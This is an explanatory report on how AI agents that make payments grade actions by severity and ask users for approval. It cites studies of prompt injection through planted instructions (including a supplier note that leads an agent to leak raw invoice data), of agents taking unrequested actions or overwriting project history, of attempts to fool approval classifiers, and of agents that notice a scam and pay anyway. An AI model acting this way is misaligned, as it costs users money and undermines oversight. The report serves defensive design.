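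These figures include people who answered "unsure", so they are generous estimates of how many noticed. Far fewer people could describe the attack: 2.7% of those who saw the static notice and 17.2% of those who saw the interrupting dialog.

The paper reports group sizes of roughly 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. With the smaller groups, the results for the persistent and interrupting warnings differ by only three people, too few to rank them. Both warnings did better than a single notice at the start, which only 24% of recipients remembered seeing. Even when a dialog stopped people at the suspicious reply, three quarters of them noticed nothing wrong.

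The persistent and interrupting warnings often raised trust in the agent among people who noticed nothing wrong. One participant said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues explain that people treat a warning as evidence of a well-run system. Someone who sees an alert, checks and finds nothing may reasonably conclude that the system is monitoring for problems and that the work is fine. The warning then makes the deception more convincing. An agent that attaches a general caution to every payment could have the same effect on its users.

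How much the interruption helped depended on how hard it was to check the agent's work.

| Task | Noticed, static notice | Noticed, interrupting dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answering a question from the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |

A person can see that a cover letter is poor by rereading it. To discover that a fare is too high, they have to look it up elsewhere, and to find a leak in the email task, they had to go through what the agent had sent. The dialog made people stop, but they still had to do this checking themselves. The dialog figures may rest on only about twenty people per task, so the exact percentages mean little. The pattern is still worrying for anyone designing confirmations, because interruption helped least in the two tasks most like buying something or agreeing to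 terms.

Knowing that a task was risky did little to help participants notice attacks. They rated a medical task as the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. Participants who had felt confident beforehand that they could spot problems did no better than the rest.

### Checking work that looks finished

People are also bad at catching an agent's honest mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

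The people who caught a defect spent almost twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8). Skill also helped. Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners. In HAT-Lab, technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other people, which Li and colleagues call the expert's paradox, but the difference amounts to only a few participants. Expertise probably helps when the error is in something the expert knows how to read.

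A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the same holds for purchases, someone whose agent has just booked the wrong hotel will examine the next booking closely and may approve the one after that with little scrutiny.

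In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to improve the display of an agent that browses the web, in three studies of 12 people each. In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

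The second study compared shorter summaries. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study tested the designs on different tasks, which may account for some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart mainly shows that process.

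In the last study, the researchers combined the list with links to the evidence. People who found an error did so in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was higher, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The study had 12 participants, so all of these estimates are rough, and the true effect on accuracy could be zero or even a small loss.

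A column of green ticks was likely one cause of the false confidence. The interface ticked a requirement whenever the agent recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong. A confirmation screen with a green tick beside "within budget" would have the same flaw if the agent supplied the tick.

### Watching an agent use a website

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied agents that operate a screen as a person would. They built websites with 16 dark patterns, which are designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, that push visitors into choices they did not intend. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others by watching recordings, which they could pause or skip to show disagreement.

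People avoided ten of the sixteen deceptive patterns more often when supervising the agent, Operator, than when acting alone. They avoided four equally often and two less often. For pre-ticked boxes, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. The improvement was partly due to Operator, which had avoided eleven of the patterns in an earlier test without supervision and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five had the lowest avoidance rates when people supervised, between 25% and 82%, so most of the failures came at points where the agent would have handed the decision to a person.

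Participants nearly always examined what the agent was doing when it explicitly asked, for instance before placing an order. Anthropic describes people clicking reflexively, and these participants may have behaved differently because the requests were rare. But they tended to look only at what the agent had chosen. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," said one. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and eight described switching between its written plan and the screen, which made them miss some of its actions. Participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms and search, but wanted to make financial decisions themselves.

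Changing when agents ask for approval may not solve this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on agents' summaries of their own work, cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents. The method affected how many problem actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them.

### Small purchases that nobody requested

The study closest to everyday spending is more encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and seven went beyond it. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each action based on a plain description that included the amount or recipient.

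That group approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the others.

| Action that the user had not requested | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

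Excluding the phone call, which most people would not mind, Yan's participants approved 32% of the unrequested actions. They refused about two thirds of these more serious oversteps, while Anthropic's testers refused about one dangerous command in seven. Yan's participants read plain sentences and saw only 18 prompts, and either fact could explain much of the difference. No real money was at stake, though, and some participants may have thought that $12 for insurance was a good idea.

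Yan also tested two designs that asked for approval less often. One blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% when people decided on every action. Participants said they felt about equally in control with all three designs. A provider will therefore learn very little about whether its confirmations protect users by asking them whether they feel in control.

### What carries over from browser warnings

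As with browser warnings, people seem to respond less to agents' prompts as they see more of them, and notices that leave them free to carry on seem to have little effect. They probably also skip details, as they do in browsers. Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they often skipped or gave up on reading the reasoning that agents display because there was too much of it.

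Wang, Li and Tian compare approval fatigue to browser users clicking through more than 90% of certificate warnings without reading them. Some laboratory studies found similar rates, but in real use people heeded certificate warnings more often, and they heeded most phishing warnings. People may therefore take an agent's confirmation prompts seriously if the prompts are rare and usually justified. Designers of payment confirmations most need to know whether this holds over months of normal use, which none of these agent studies tested.

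Approval prompts from agents can be easier to judge than security warnings. Few people can tell whether a certificate error means an attack, but an agent's user often knows whether they wanted travel insurance. Wang, Li and Tian argue that people must stay involved because a request rarely contains everything the user cares about and no model can supply what is missing. But users can catch only the errors they can recognise from the prompt, so they may miss an inflated fare.

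Most of the other differences make the designer's job harder. A phishing page comes from a stranger, whereas the user has chosen the agent and given it the job. Li and colleagues describe people shifting from asking themselves "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?" Users also have more reason to approve, because refusing delays work they want finished.

A browser also writes its own warning, so the operator of a phishing page can't change the wording, but an agent may write the description that its user relies on. The approval prompt should therefore take the recipient and amount directly from the payment request.

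AI agents can also ask for approval very often. Some of Anthropic's testers saw 50 prompts in a single session, which is more than the number of certificate warnings most Chrome users see in four years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, both name approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking users to approve each action.

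Finally, an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared four approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks normal.

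Spending can build up in the same way. An agent that asks before each purchase could propose thirty $20 advertisements to someone who meant to spend $200 in all. A running total in the prompt would reveal the overspending. In the invoice case, the user would need to know what the agent had put into the file several steps earlier.

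## Grading actions by severity and deciding when to ask

To keep confirmations rare, an agent has to stop only at the actions that matter. This means estimating each action's severity, which is how much harm it would do if it were wrong, and how likely it is that the user doesn't want it. An action can be high on one measure and low on the other. Someone who types "send my builder $18,000" almost certainly wants that payment despite its size, while the journalist whose agent bought the $31 eggs didn't want the purchase even though it was small.

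### Five questions about an action

Like a confirmation, grading belongs just before the tool call runs.

1. Can the user undo it, and at what cost? Anyone can delete a draft. Returning a parcel costs postage and time, and nobody can recall an email.
2. How much is at stake? The figure should include later payments and leave out whatever the user would get back. A subscription at $30 a month with a one-year minimum puts $360 at stake.
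3. Who bears the loss? The user chose to run an agent, but the person whom an agent removed from a waitlist did not.
4. Does it bind anyone legally? Almost every purchase is a contract, so the useful test is whether any duty outlasts the payment, such as a notice period or a promise to buy again.
5. How explicitly did the user ask for it? "Pay the plumber's $240 invoice" names a payee and an amount. "Get the bathroom sorted out" names neither.

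The answers about reversal, amount, victims and legal duties determine the size of the loss. How explicitly the user asked for the action affects only the chance that it is unwanted, so it should not change the severity level. Anthropic kept the two separate when it graded flagged coding sessions. If a designer merged them, the $18,000 payment to the builder would get a low grade because the user had requested it, and a wrong digit in the account number would then get through as a minor error.

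### Published scales and their gaps

The most detailed published severity scale, from *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), was designed to measure how much harm an attacker does after hijacking an agent.

| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful |
| L1 | Tried something harmful, but a control stopped it |
| L2 | Something reversible that affected only the user |
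| L3 | Something irreversible that affected only the user |
| L4 | Something that reached another person, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | Gave someone lasting access or extra powers |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions that grew worse step by step |

For each completed action, the software checks first whether it gave anyone access, then whether it reached someone else, then whether it was irreversible. The first check that applies sets the action's severity level, and the session takes the level of its most severe action.

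Grading actions by their effect caught an attack that a simpler test missed. In a simulated office, attacks on an agent running GPT-4o mini succeeded 40% of the time. Removing dangerous tools, including email, with a filter reduced the recorded rate to zero. But in one of the 55 filtered sessions, the agent still reached the attacker by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The original test checked only for an email, but the session was graded L4 on the severity scale because the invitation had gone to an outsider.

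The scale's main gap for payments is that it doesn't account for the amount. Sending a stranger $5 and sending a stranger $50,000 are both L4. It also doesn't consider reversibility once an action reaches another person, so an invitation that the user can cancel gets the same level as an email that nobody can take back.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) uses a simpler lookup with three tiers. The top tier covers anything that moves money or sends out a password or code. The middle tier covers messages, shared data and deletions, and the bottom tier covers reversible changes that stay with the user. This is easy to program, but it ignores the amount and puts every message in the middle tier, so the email that committed Heyneman to the sponsorship would rank below buying a coffee.

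Lia and Roy Dipta also found that agents don't become more careful by themselves as the stakes rise. In their tests, someone other than the user sent a message requesting a change to the task, such as a different payee. Agents complied in 45% of runs when the request involved money or credentials and in 46% when it involved something reversible. The agents had instructions never to ask for confirmation, so the tests don't show whether they would otherwise have asked. The results do suggest that software outside the agent should grade the severity of each action.

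Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, grades actions only by irreversibility (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is labelled "always", so the user must approve it. Scrolling is labelled "never", so it goes ahead. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe", so a component called the action guard passes the click to a second model, which decides whether to ask the user.

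On the web, nearly every important action is a button click, so most of the hard cases go to the second model. The labels can't distinguish a $3 purchase from a $3,000 one. In a study of 12 users, six thought the guard hadn't needed to ask before adding an item to a shopping basket, which they considered low risk. Participants did want it to ask before payments, emails and subscriptions.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, grade actions on both reversibility and impact. They recommend that the software first block forbidden actions, then allow those known to be safe, and send only the rest to a person. However, they don't say where the boundaries between levels of impact should lie, which a designer needs to know to implement these rules.

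### A four-level scale

The scale below combines these ideas and adds amounts. An action takes the highest level for which it meets any one condition.

| Level | Conditions | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 1, trivial | The user can undo it completely and for nothing, and it affects nobody else | Go ahead and keep a record |
| 2, minor | The user could lose up to $100, or it reaches someone else but could do them hardly any harm | Go ahead if the user clearly asked for it; otherwise ask if the question is worth its cost |
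| 3, serious | The user could lose $100 to $2,000; or other people could suffer real harm; or confidential information leaves the user's control; or a duty outlasts the payment | Ask every time |
| 4, critical | Someone could lose more than $2,000; or a duty lasts more than a year; or someone else gains control of the user's money or accounts | Ask and add another safeguard, or block |

The dollar amounts would suit a fairly comfortable household, but the user should be able to set them, since a student might want to halve them and a firm might multiply them by ten. For things without a price, such as family photographs, the designer can ask what the user would pay to get them back. If the software can't find out something important, such as whether a ticket is refundable, it should assume the worse answer.

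Here is how eight actions come out.

| Action | Level | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft email | 1 | The user can delete it |
| Email a supplier to ask for a price list | 2 | Nobody can recall it, but a mistake costs almost nothing |
| Order $40 of printer paper | 2 | The user can lose at most $40 |
| Buy a $600 nonrefundable flight | 3 | The amount |
| Post a public complaint about a named builder | 3 | The builder bears the harm |
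| Share a folder of tax records with an outside accountant | 3 | The user can withdraw access but not copies that already exist |
| Transfer $18,000 to a new payee | 4 | The amount |
| Accept a two-year cleaning contract at $400 a month | 4 | The total is $9,600, and the duty lasts two years |

The agent could accept the cleaning contract with the same email tool it used to ask for the price list. If the software graded the contract only by its first payment of $400, it would assign level 3.

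### When a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking if it prevents more loss than it causes, that is, if *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the user doesn't want the action, *d* is the chance that the person catches the problem when asked, *L* is the loss if the action goes ahead anyway, and *c* is the loss caused by asking.

If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the person stops a share *d* of the unwanted actions, which leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, but the user pays *c* every time. Asking is therefore better when

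*p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c* < *pL*,

which simplifies to

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose 2% of proposed payments are unwanted, so *p* = 0.02. A pessimistic value for *d* is 0.136, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. A more hopeful value is 0.6, since when prompts were few and in plain language, people in Yan's study refused about 60% of the actions they hadn't requested.

| | $40 order | $18,000 transfer |
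|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without asking | $0.80 | $360 |
| Saved by asking, *d* = 0.136 | $0.11 | $49 |
| Left after asking, *d* = 0.136 | $0.69 | $311 |
| Saved by asking, *d* = 0.6 | $0.48 | $216 |
| Left after asking, *d* = 0.6 | $0.32 | $144 |

The first cost of asking is the user's time. At $30 an hour, a 15-second confirmation costs 12.5 cents. On the pessimistic figures, that is already slightly more than the 11 cents that asking about the $40 order would save. Asking about the transfer would save much more than 12.5 cents.

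Each prompt also makes people less attentive to later ones, which may cost far more than the time spent answering it. The testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, or roughly 0.24 percentage points per prompt. If the $18,000 transfer comes up later in the same session, each earlier prompt adds about 0.24% of $360, or 86 cents, to the expected loss on it. A question about printer paper would then save 11 cents and cost about 99 cents.

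That estimate is rough, because fatigue may not explain the whole decline and the decline may not be steady. But even if the true effect were a tenth as large, asking about the paper would cost 21 cents, nearly twice what it saves.

With *p* and *d* as above, asking is worthwhile for losses above about $46 if only time is counted, and above about $360 if the attention estimate is right. The $100 boundary between levels 2 and 3 falls between these thresholds. A better confirmation raises *d*, which lowers the threshold. With *d* at 0.6 and only time counted, the threshold is about $10.

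The user's instructions affect the rule through *p*. If someone has typed the payee and the amount of the $18,000 transfer, *p* might be as low as one in a thousand, but the question would still be worth asking because it would save about $2.45. If the agent decided on the $40 order by itself, *p* might be 20%. The question would then save about $1.09, enough to justify asking even if it cost 99 cents. How clearly the user asked can therefore determine whether the agent should confirm a small purchase, but the agent should rarely skip confirmation for a large one.

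These values of *p* are guesses, but a provider can get better ones by counting in its own records how often users refuse, cancel or return what the agent proposed. It should count each kind of action separately, because a repeat order of paper towels is unwanted much less often than a payment to a new supplier. The value of *c* should also include the trouble caused when people refuse something they wanted, which happened to 6% of the necessary actions in Yan's study.

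### The loss that remains after asking

A confirmation is clearly worth having for the $18,000 transfer, but on the pessimistic figures it reduces the expected loss by only $49, from $360 to $311. The user still faces about a 1.7% chance of losing the whole $18,000, and a household can't spread that risk over thousands of transfers as a bank can. Actions at level 4 therefore need more than a confirmation.

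A limit reduces the amount that can be lost. If the agent can move no more than $2,000 and asks the user to confirm each transfer, the expected loss is about $35 per transfer. The user makes larger transfers personally. A limit takes little work to add and doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it is usually the best place to start.

A delay gives the user another chance to notice a problem. If the bank holds the $18,000 for a day and half of the users who missed the problem spot it in that time, the remaining loss falls from $311 to $156. This works only if someone tells them about the payment during the delay, and a day's delay is no use for an offer that expires in an hour.

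A second approver helps little if both people are equally inattentive, reducing the loss only from $311 to $269. If each catches 60% of problems, the loss falls from $144 to $58. Both estimates assume that the approvers make mistakes independently, but two people who read the same misleading screen will probably make the same mistake. The second approver should at least get the invoice or contract from somewhere other than the agent.

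Blocking an action prevents the loss, but it also means the agent can't do it for the user. It makes sense where legitimate requests are rare, or where the user can easily do the job without the agent. Changing the bank account that receives customers' payments is a good candidate, since a firm may do it once in several years and a thief would want to do it immediately.

### Letting a classifier decide first

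Software can also reduce the number of questions people have to answer by screening each action first. Anthropic describes how Claude Code's automatic mode does this.

1. Fixed rules let through tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, together with any specific commands the user has allowed. The software ignores permissions broad enough to let an agent run any code it likes.
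2. Edits to files inside the user's project also go through, because the user can review and reverse them.
3. A classifier examines everything else and answers only whether to block it. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the answer is to block, the classifier examines the same material again, but this time it reasons through the case before it decides.

If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. The user usually hears nothing unless the refusals accumulate.

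In both checks, the classifier compares the action with more than twenty block rules, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. It considers a command's effects as well as its wording, so if an agent writes and runs a script, the classifier judges what the script does. It also interprets consent narrowly. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission to act. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. An agent asked to pay "Dave the plumber" would make the same mistake if it paid the contact with the most similar name.

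Anthropic measured the errors after each check.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the quick check | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| After both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The quick check alone would block about one in twelve harmless actions, which would make the agent tiresome to use. The slower check clears nearly all of those but also releases some dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the actions blocked by the quick check alone would be dangerous, compared with about 17% of those still blocked after both checks. Most blocks would still be false alarms, but the agent responds by trying another approach, so they cause the user little inconvenience.

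The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real actions, so the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A payment classifier would probably have the same problem, because approval of one supplier invoice is easy to mistake for permission to pay the next.

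Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, reducing its miss rate from 12% to 7% on cases that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, used to try to fool it. Anthropic also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%. One important cause was that file edits skip the classifier. For payments, this is a reason to be wary of letting any type of action skip the check because that type is normally harmless.

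OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. It works mostly inside a sandbox, a restricted space where its actions can't reach the rest of the computer or the network, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those, so the user had to deal with three, instead of the 720 they would have seen under manual approval.

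On artificial test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of the three most serious kinds of prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still found ways to mislead it into approving commands. These rates are all for coding, so a provider that wants a classifier for payments will have to measure its own rates.

### The confirmation rules of current agents

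As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Computer use*, written for developers who build agents that operate a browser or a computer, set out a severity scale with three levels of confirmation.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| The user takes over | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| The agent always asks just before acting | Payments; deletions; messages to other people; changes to who has access; medical matters; unsubscribing from notifications |
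| Permission in the original request is enough | Logging in to a site that the user named; uploading or renaming files; sending specific personal data that the user agreed to send |

The guidance grades actions by kind rather than size, so it treats unsubscribing from notifications the same as making an $18,000 payment. On the four-level scale, unsubscribing would be level 1 or 2 and the payment would be level 4.

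Its advice on timing is more useful. The agent should do as much safe work as it can and then ask immediately before the risky step, when the details are known. It may combine several risky steps in one confirmation only if they are clearly defined and about to happen. Typing personal data into a form counts as sending it, so the agent has to ask first. Only the user's own instructions count as permission, so a web page or an email can't authorise anything, however official it looks. That rule matters in practice because, when Lia and Roy Dipta tested agents with several hazards at once, the agents followed someone else's instruction in 46% of the runs in which they read it.

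OpenAI's consumer agents have followed stricter rules for money. AARP reports that ChatGPT's agent asks before making a purchase or sending an email and that OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers. It also pauses when a task needs a login. An earlier computer-operating agent had a "Watch Mode" that required the user to watch while it worked on certain high-risk sites, such as email. ChatGPT Wallet still requires approval for every purchase.

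It's hard to tell how reliably these agents follow their rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model caused fewer unwanted outcomes than the other leading models tested. But OpenAI ran that comparison without the automatic reviewer and confirmation policy that its customers normally get, so the result doesn't show how often the finished product asks before making a payment. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* describes safety evaluations and attempts by testers to make the model misbehave, but general safety evaluations don't measure how often a model skips a required confirmation.

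A designer who uses someone else's model should not rely on it to ask for the user's approval. The payment service can refuse any request without a recorded approval for that payee and amount. The agent's training then affects how smoothly a purchase goes, but the purchase still requires the user's approval.

### Agents that notice a scam and pay anyway

An agent can also recognise that something is wrong and still not stop. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites, including fake shops and investment schemes, and gave agents ordinary tasks on them. Each scam site showed a sign of the fraud before the final payment or submission. For comparison, the agents also worked on 53 legitimate sites.

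Agents running on six models fell for 11% to 35% of the scams. They completed 28% of the scams that involved payments, but only 2% of those that involved handing over passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Model makers have apparently taught agents to guard credentials much better than money.

In 220 of the 492 runs in which an agent fell for the scam, the agent had first named a specific risk on the site. One agent booking a rental questioned a $150 deposit that was payable to a private individual and didn't count towards the rent, but paid it anyway. In 164 of the 220 runs, the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning, so a person reading the messages it wrote alongside its actions would not have seen it.

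Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually gave the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit, such as "spend up to $200", as approval for any unexpected fee that fit within it. Other agents, given the same request and terms, concluded that the user had not agreed to those terms. A spending limit caps the possible loss but doesn't specify what the user wants to buy, so an unexpected fee or payee needs a new confirmation even when there is money left in the budget.

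An agent's worry is also useful evidence about *p*, whether or not the agent voices it. The software could monitor the agent's reasoning for such concerns and ask the user whenever one comes up before a payment. This would have prompted a question in up to 45% of the runs that ended in fraud, but the agent showed no specific concern in the rest.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy. They added a sentence to the task warning that some sites might be scams and telling the agent to check before paying. Across the three models they tested, this cut the share of successful scams by 24 percentage points and the share of tasks completed on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scams and wrongly flagged between 0% and 9% of the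 legitimate sites, depending on the model. A provider could put that question to a separate model before the first payment to any new seller. Because most sellers are honest, many of the alarms would be false, so it would be better for an alarm to trigger a confirmation than to block the purchase.

The exact rates will differ in real use. The sites were reconstructions with the warning signs made visible, whereas real scammers take more care to hide them, and several of the agents ran on small models such as Claude Haiku 5.5.

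### How grading fails in practice

Many small payments can get past a limit that applies to each one separately. The technology company Beeble gives a $200 cap per transaction as an example of the controls on Visa's agent payments, with a monthly cap as another option. With only the per-transaction cap, an agent could make twenty payments of $190 and spend $3,800 without reaching the limit. The asking rule fails in the same way if the software applies it to each payment alone. If the agent has misunderstood the task, all twenty payments are unwanted, and *L* is $3,800. The software should therefore grade each payment by the total for that task or payee, including what the agent has already spent. This series would then reach level 4 at the eleventh payment, when the total passes $2,000.

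The designer should use ordinary code, not a model, to add up the effects of successive actions. Owiredu-Ashley asked three leading models to grade recorded sessions on the L0 to L6 scale. They matched the reference grade 86% to 97% of the time, but all three missed every chain of escalating actions because they graded the worst single step. Only a few sessions contained such a chain.

A failed payment can have a similar effect. Lia and Roy Dipta made some actions return an error that didn't show whether the action had gone through. Agents mishandled this in about half of the runs, most often by retrying without checking, and in roughly two fifths of the mishandled runs the action took effect twice. If the action was a payment, the user paid twice after approving it once. Each approval should therefore work for only one payment, and the payment service should reject a second request with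 the same approval.

"Always allow" settings fail because they outlast the situation in which the user chose them. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python". One person had permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

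Amazon's design guidance, Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), offers users three choices: allow this time, allow for this chat, or always allow. For a single consequential action, it asks users only to approve or reject. This division is sensible, but the lasting permissions still apply to a tool by name. For a payment tool, "always allow" should instead mean something like "pay this electricity company up to $150 a month until December". The user still avoids a monthly question, and the permission doesn't cover a new payee or a bill above the limit.

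Grading actions by tool name causes problems well beyond permissions. An upload may be routine if it goes to a firm's private storage but a serious leak if it goes to a public site, so Claude Code's classifier now checks the destination first. Even reversibility depends on the setting. Owiredu-Ashley treats adding text to a file as irreversible because the simulated office keeps no earlier versions, but most modern document systems would make it easy to undo.

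The tool's name can still set a minimum level. A tool that transfers money should never fall below level 2, whatever the amount. The software can then raise the level according to the recipient, the amount and the terms. For messages, a model has to read the text and decide whether it accepts an offer, makes a promise or reveals something confidential. The model will sometimes be wrong, so a firm that can't risk an accidental contract could also tell its counterparties that no agreement is binding until a named person has signed it.

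## Making the severity levels look and behave differently

Grading an action by severity helps only if the person can see the grade. If an agent uses the same box and the same two buttons to ask about a $40 order of printer paper and an $18,000 transfer, people get used to answering the many small orders one way and answer the transfer the same way.

Vance and colleagues measured this effect in *The Fog of Warnings*. They paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. Some participants saw a security warning after the first picture. Others had to dismiss 14 routine notices about their score before they saw the warning. These notices imitated Firefox's permission requests. The click-through rates below are converted from the odds in the paper.

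| Warning | Resemblance to the routine notices | Seen at the start | Seen after 14 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site wants to know your location | Very close | 25% | 46% |
| A site wants to install a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet that contains small programs | Slight | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program to the computer | Slight | 3% | 3% |

The routine notices made people more likely to click through a warning that looked similar, even though it was the first one they saw in the task. Tiredness probably wasn't the reason, because people who saw a picture of a yellow duck at the same point reacted about as fast as those who saw it at the start. The result for the other two warnings is less certain, because so few people clicked through them that a moderate increase could have gone undetected.

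An agent's most serious confirmations should look and behave as differently as possible from its progress messages, even though designers usually want everything in a product to look alike.

### Signal words on product labels

Manufacturers already grade the warnings on their products. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) publishes standard Z535.4, which assigns each grade a signal word and a colour. Signal words appear in capitals here to distinguish the grade WARNING from warnings in general.

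| Signal word | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| DANGER | Red | The hazard will cause death or serious injury if nobody avoids it |
| WARNING | Orange | The hazard could cause death or serious injury |
| CAUTION | Yellow | The hazard could cause minor or moderate injury |
| NOTICE | Blue | The message has nothing to do with physical injury |

DANGER and WARNING refer to the same harm and differ only in how likely it is, whereas CAUTION refers to a smaller harm. Each word therefore combines severity and probability. An agent's confirmation should keep the two apart, because a very large payment can be exactly what the user wanted. The display can show the severity level and, on a separate line, any reason for suspicion, such as a payee the user has never paid before.

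The standard's definitions don't suit financial actions either, because taken literally they would make an $18,000 transfer a NOTICE. CEMA's *ANSI Z535.4*, a summary from a trade association for conveyor makers, quotes the rule that DANGER "is to be limited to the most extreme situations". MySafetySign's *Definitions for Danger, Warning, Caution Signs that follow ANSI Z535 Standards* adds, from the related standard for safety tags, that DANGER is not for property damage.

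Jarrard, Simpson and Wogalter (1994), in *Influence of warning label words on perceived hazard level*, found that people rated DANGER as clearly more hazardous than NOTE, but their ratings of CAUTION and WARNING did not differ significantly. People also associate red with DANGER fairly consistently but disagree about which colours suit CAUTION and WARNING. These findings come from ratings of labels rather than observed behaviour, but people who can't rank two words when asked are unlikely to do so while busy with something else.

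### Aircraft alerts

The US Federal Aviation Administration rule *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) sorts alerts for airline pilots into three levels of urgency. A warning requires the crew to notice and respond immediately. A caution requires them to notice immediately and respond later. An advisory requires them to know about something that may need a response later.

Warnings must be red, and cautions amber or yellow. Both must reach the crew through at least two senses, for instance as a light and a sound. The rule also limits other uses of these colours in the cockpit. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the FAA guidance that accompanies the rule, explains that crews might otherwise become desensitised to the colours and take longer to process an alert. A manufacturer must show a need to use red for anything else, such as storms on a weather radar. If an agent's interface uses red for level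 4, the designer should not also use it for unread messages or discount offers.

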